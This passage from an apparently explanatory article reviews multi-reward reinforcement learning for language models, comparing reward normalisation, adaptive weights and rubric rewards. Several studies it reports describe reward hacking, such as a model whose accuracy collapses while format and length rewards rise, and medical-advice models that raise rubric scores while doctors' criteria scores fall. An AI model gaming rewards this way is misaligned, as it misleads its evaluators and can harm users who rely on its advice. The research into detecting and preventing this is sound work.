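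Adding rewards before standardising them also loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two rewards that are each either 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns both, GRPO gives the same advantages as if the other had earned only one, because standardising the total removes the difference in size. Standardising each reward separately makes the advantages twice as large when the second answer earns both rewards as when it earns one.

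Researchers compared two ways of combining a correctness reward and a format reward, using tasks in which a model has to call software tools. Training on the plain sum of the rewards raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 17.9% to 30.2%, and its share of correctly formatted answers from 4.7% to 76.3%. When each reward was normalised separately, the figures were 32.8% and 80.7%.

The results on mathematics were less even. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started with 55.4% accuracy on AIME, a difficult school competition, but 85.6% of its answers were longer than the target of 4,000 tokens. Training on the plain sum of the correctness and length rewards cut that share to 2.1%, but accuracy fell to 50.2%. With separate normalisation, the share fell to 0.2% and accuracy to 53.1%. On most of the other mathematics tests, accuracy rose slightly with both methods. Halving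 the weight on length had little effect, much as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With separate normalisation, AIME accuracy rose to 57.7%, above where it had started, and 12.3% of answers were too long. The change helped less with plain GRPO, which reached 53.3% accuracy with 29.2% of answers too long.

Normalising gives the rewards equal influence, so it doesn't protect a reward that should take priority. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with Ichihara and colleagues' method, the model solved 21.7% of the problems with the brevity reward and 2.1% with the negative-answer reward, no better than with the plain sum. Ichihara and colleagues warn against equal weights when one objective, such as safety, matters more than another.

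### Weights that change during training

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy collapsed from 0.258 to 0.090, but the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because format and length together rose from 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2. A correct, well-formatted answer of the right length would still have scored 3, but the model was producing fewer correct answers to learn from.

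Their remedy is to recalculate the weights as training proceeds. Each reward's weight is proportional to the product of three factors:

- **Shortfall:** log(1 + e^(5 × gap)), where the gap is the average of all the rewards minus this reward's own average. The factor is large for a reward that lags behind.
- **Volatility:** 1 + (standard deviation / average), which is large for a reward that is still unreliable.
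- **Progress:** a factor that falls when the reward has recently improved and rises when it has stagnated or got worse.

The weights are then rescaled so that they average 1. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, 95% have the right format, 95% have the right length, and none of these figures is changing. The weight on correctness is about 2.87, and the other two are about 0.07 each. As accuracy improves, the weights move closer together.

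The next table shows average scores out of 100 on three mathematics tests. It includes an earlier method, dynamic reward balancing (DRBO), in the version that gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 138 |
| Equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 226 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 242 |
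| Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 200 |

DRBO did better than equal weights on all three measures. The equal-weand formula therefore ranks DRBO's model higher, but training with that formula failed to find a model as good. Adaptive weights gave the highest accuracy but a lower sum of the three measures than equal weights, so whether they are better depends on how much accuracy matters compared with the other two. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer reasoning, and that the model often reached its 3,000-token limit before it could close its answer in the required format. On the easiest of the three tests, the format score was still 93.2.

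A fixed weight on accuracy, twice as large as the other two, raised accuracy only to 45.9. The algorithm also mattered. With equal weights and separate normalisation, as in *GDPO*, accuracy was 52.5 and the sum was 225. GRPO reached almost the same sum, but its accuracy was 15 points lower.

On questions that require cited sources, the adaptive weights improved both rewards compared with equal weights. They raised Qwen's correctness from 38.4 to 43.7 and its citation score from 63.7 to 74.6. For Llama-3.1-8B, correctness rose from 37.4 to 65.7 and the citation score from 81.0 to 85.4.

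In open-ended conversation, equal weights worked well. Training Qwen with them on helpfulness, correctness and coherence raised its average score from 57.9 to 78.9, and the adaptive weights added only 0.6. These three rewards tend to rise and fall together, so improving one was unlikely to come at the expense of the others. However, the same reward model supplied the rewards and scored the results, so the true improvement may be smaller.

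The main comparisons come from single training runs. Of the settings the researchers tried on mathematics, the reported ones gave the highest accuracy, but all the others also beat DRBO, with accuracies between 54.5 and 59.1.

### Rubrics

Many tasks have no single correct answer that a program can check. For these tasks, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have an AI judge decide which criteria an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) divides criteria into essential, important and optional, plus common pitfalls. It defines an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the answer. A weighted sum doesn't enforce that definition, because an answer that fails an essential criterion can make up the points on other criteria.

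In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on a summed rubric for medical advice raised its score on detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The doctors' criteria assess whether an answer gets the important decision right. Answers also became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

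The summed rubric score already ranked answers wrongly before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the score changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening answers by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged, so length was not the main problem.

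The researchers then put the same criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which rewrites each group and adds conditions that cancel its credit, scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed ones. Both scores were higher than the plain sum's, but the score on the doctors' criteria was still far below the untrained model's. An AI judge applied all the criteria, so these scores don't directly measure how useful doctors would find the answers.

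Summed rubrics worked much better elsewhere. Training on them raised the model's score on a writing test from 49.2 to 64.6, and two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. Across seven tests of writing, dialogue, medicine and science, the average score rose from 39.2 to 45.6 with the summed rubric and to 46.9 with the grouped one.

Other researchers have changed the sum in different ways:

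- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole score to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This is conditional credit inside a rubric.
- Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the judge's verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, much as the PHQ-9 treats its answers as signs of depression. A criterion counts for more if it distinguishes better between the answers in the group. This scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO on average, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hardest medical and scientific criteria.
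- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides about 30% or 50% of the criteria at random during training, much like an exam with unseen questions. This reduced exploitation of the rubric in models of three sizes, with no measurable loss on the tasks used in training. Reweighting the criteria instead did worse than leaving the rubric alone.

Li and colleagues tried leaving out the easy reward for half of the groups, chosen at random, but this didn't prevent collapse in most cases. With the negative-answer reward, Qwen3-4B kept an accuracy of 0.488, close to the 0.503 it reached when trained on correctness alone, but Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.028. Both models collapsed with the brevity reward. A shortcut could still spread in the groups that included the easy reward.

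### Easy rewards that lead to the hard one

An easy reward can help if earning it is a step towards earning a harder one. A program has to compile before it can run, and run before it can pass its tests. *CorrGRPO* (2026) combines seven rewards for programming, several of which follow this order, so a model gets some feedback even when its programs fail the tests. Adjusting for the correlations between the rewards raised average pass rates by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO, depending on the size of the model. This comparison measures the effect of the adjustment, so it doesn't show whether the extra rewards helped.

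Liu and colleagues tested the effect of adding a reward more directly. They trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to pass programming tests, with a length reward only for programs that passed all of them. In another run, they added a reward for programs that compile and run without errors. On one set of problems, CodeContests, adding this third reward to the plain sum cut the share of programs with such errors from 14.1% to 3.9% and raised the share of tests passed from 63.2% to 65.6%. However, the share of answers that were too long rose from 14.2% to 19.3%. On the other three sets, the third reward also reduced errors, and the share of tests passed changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.
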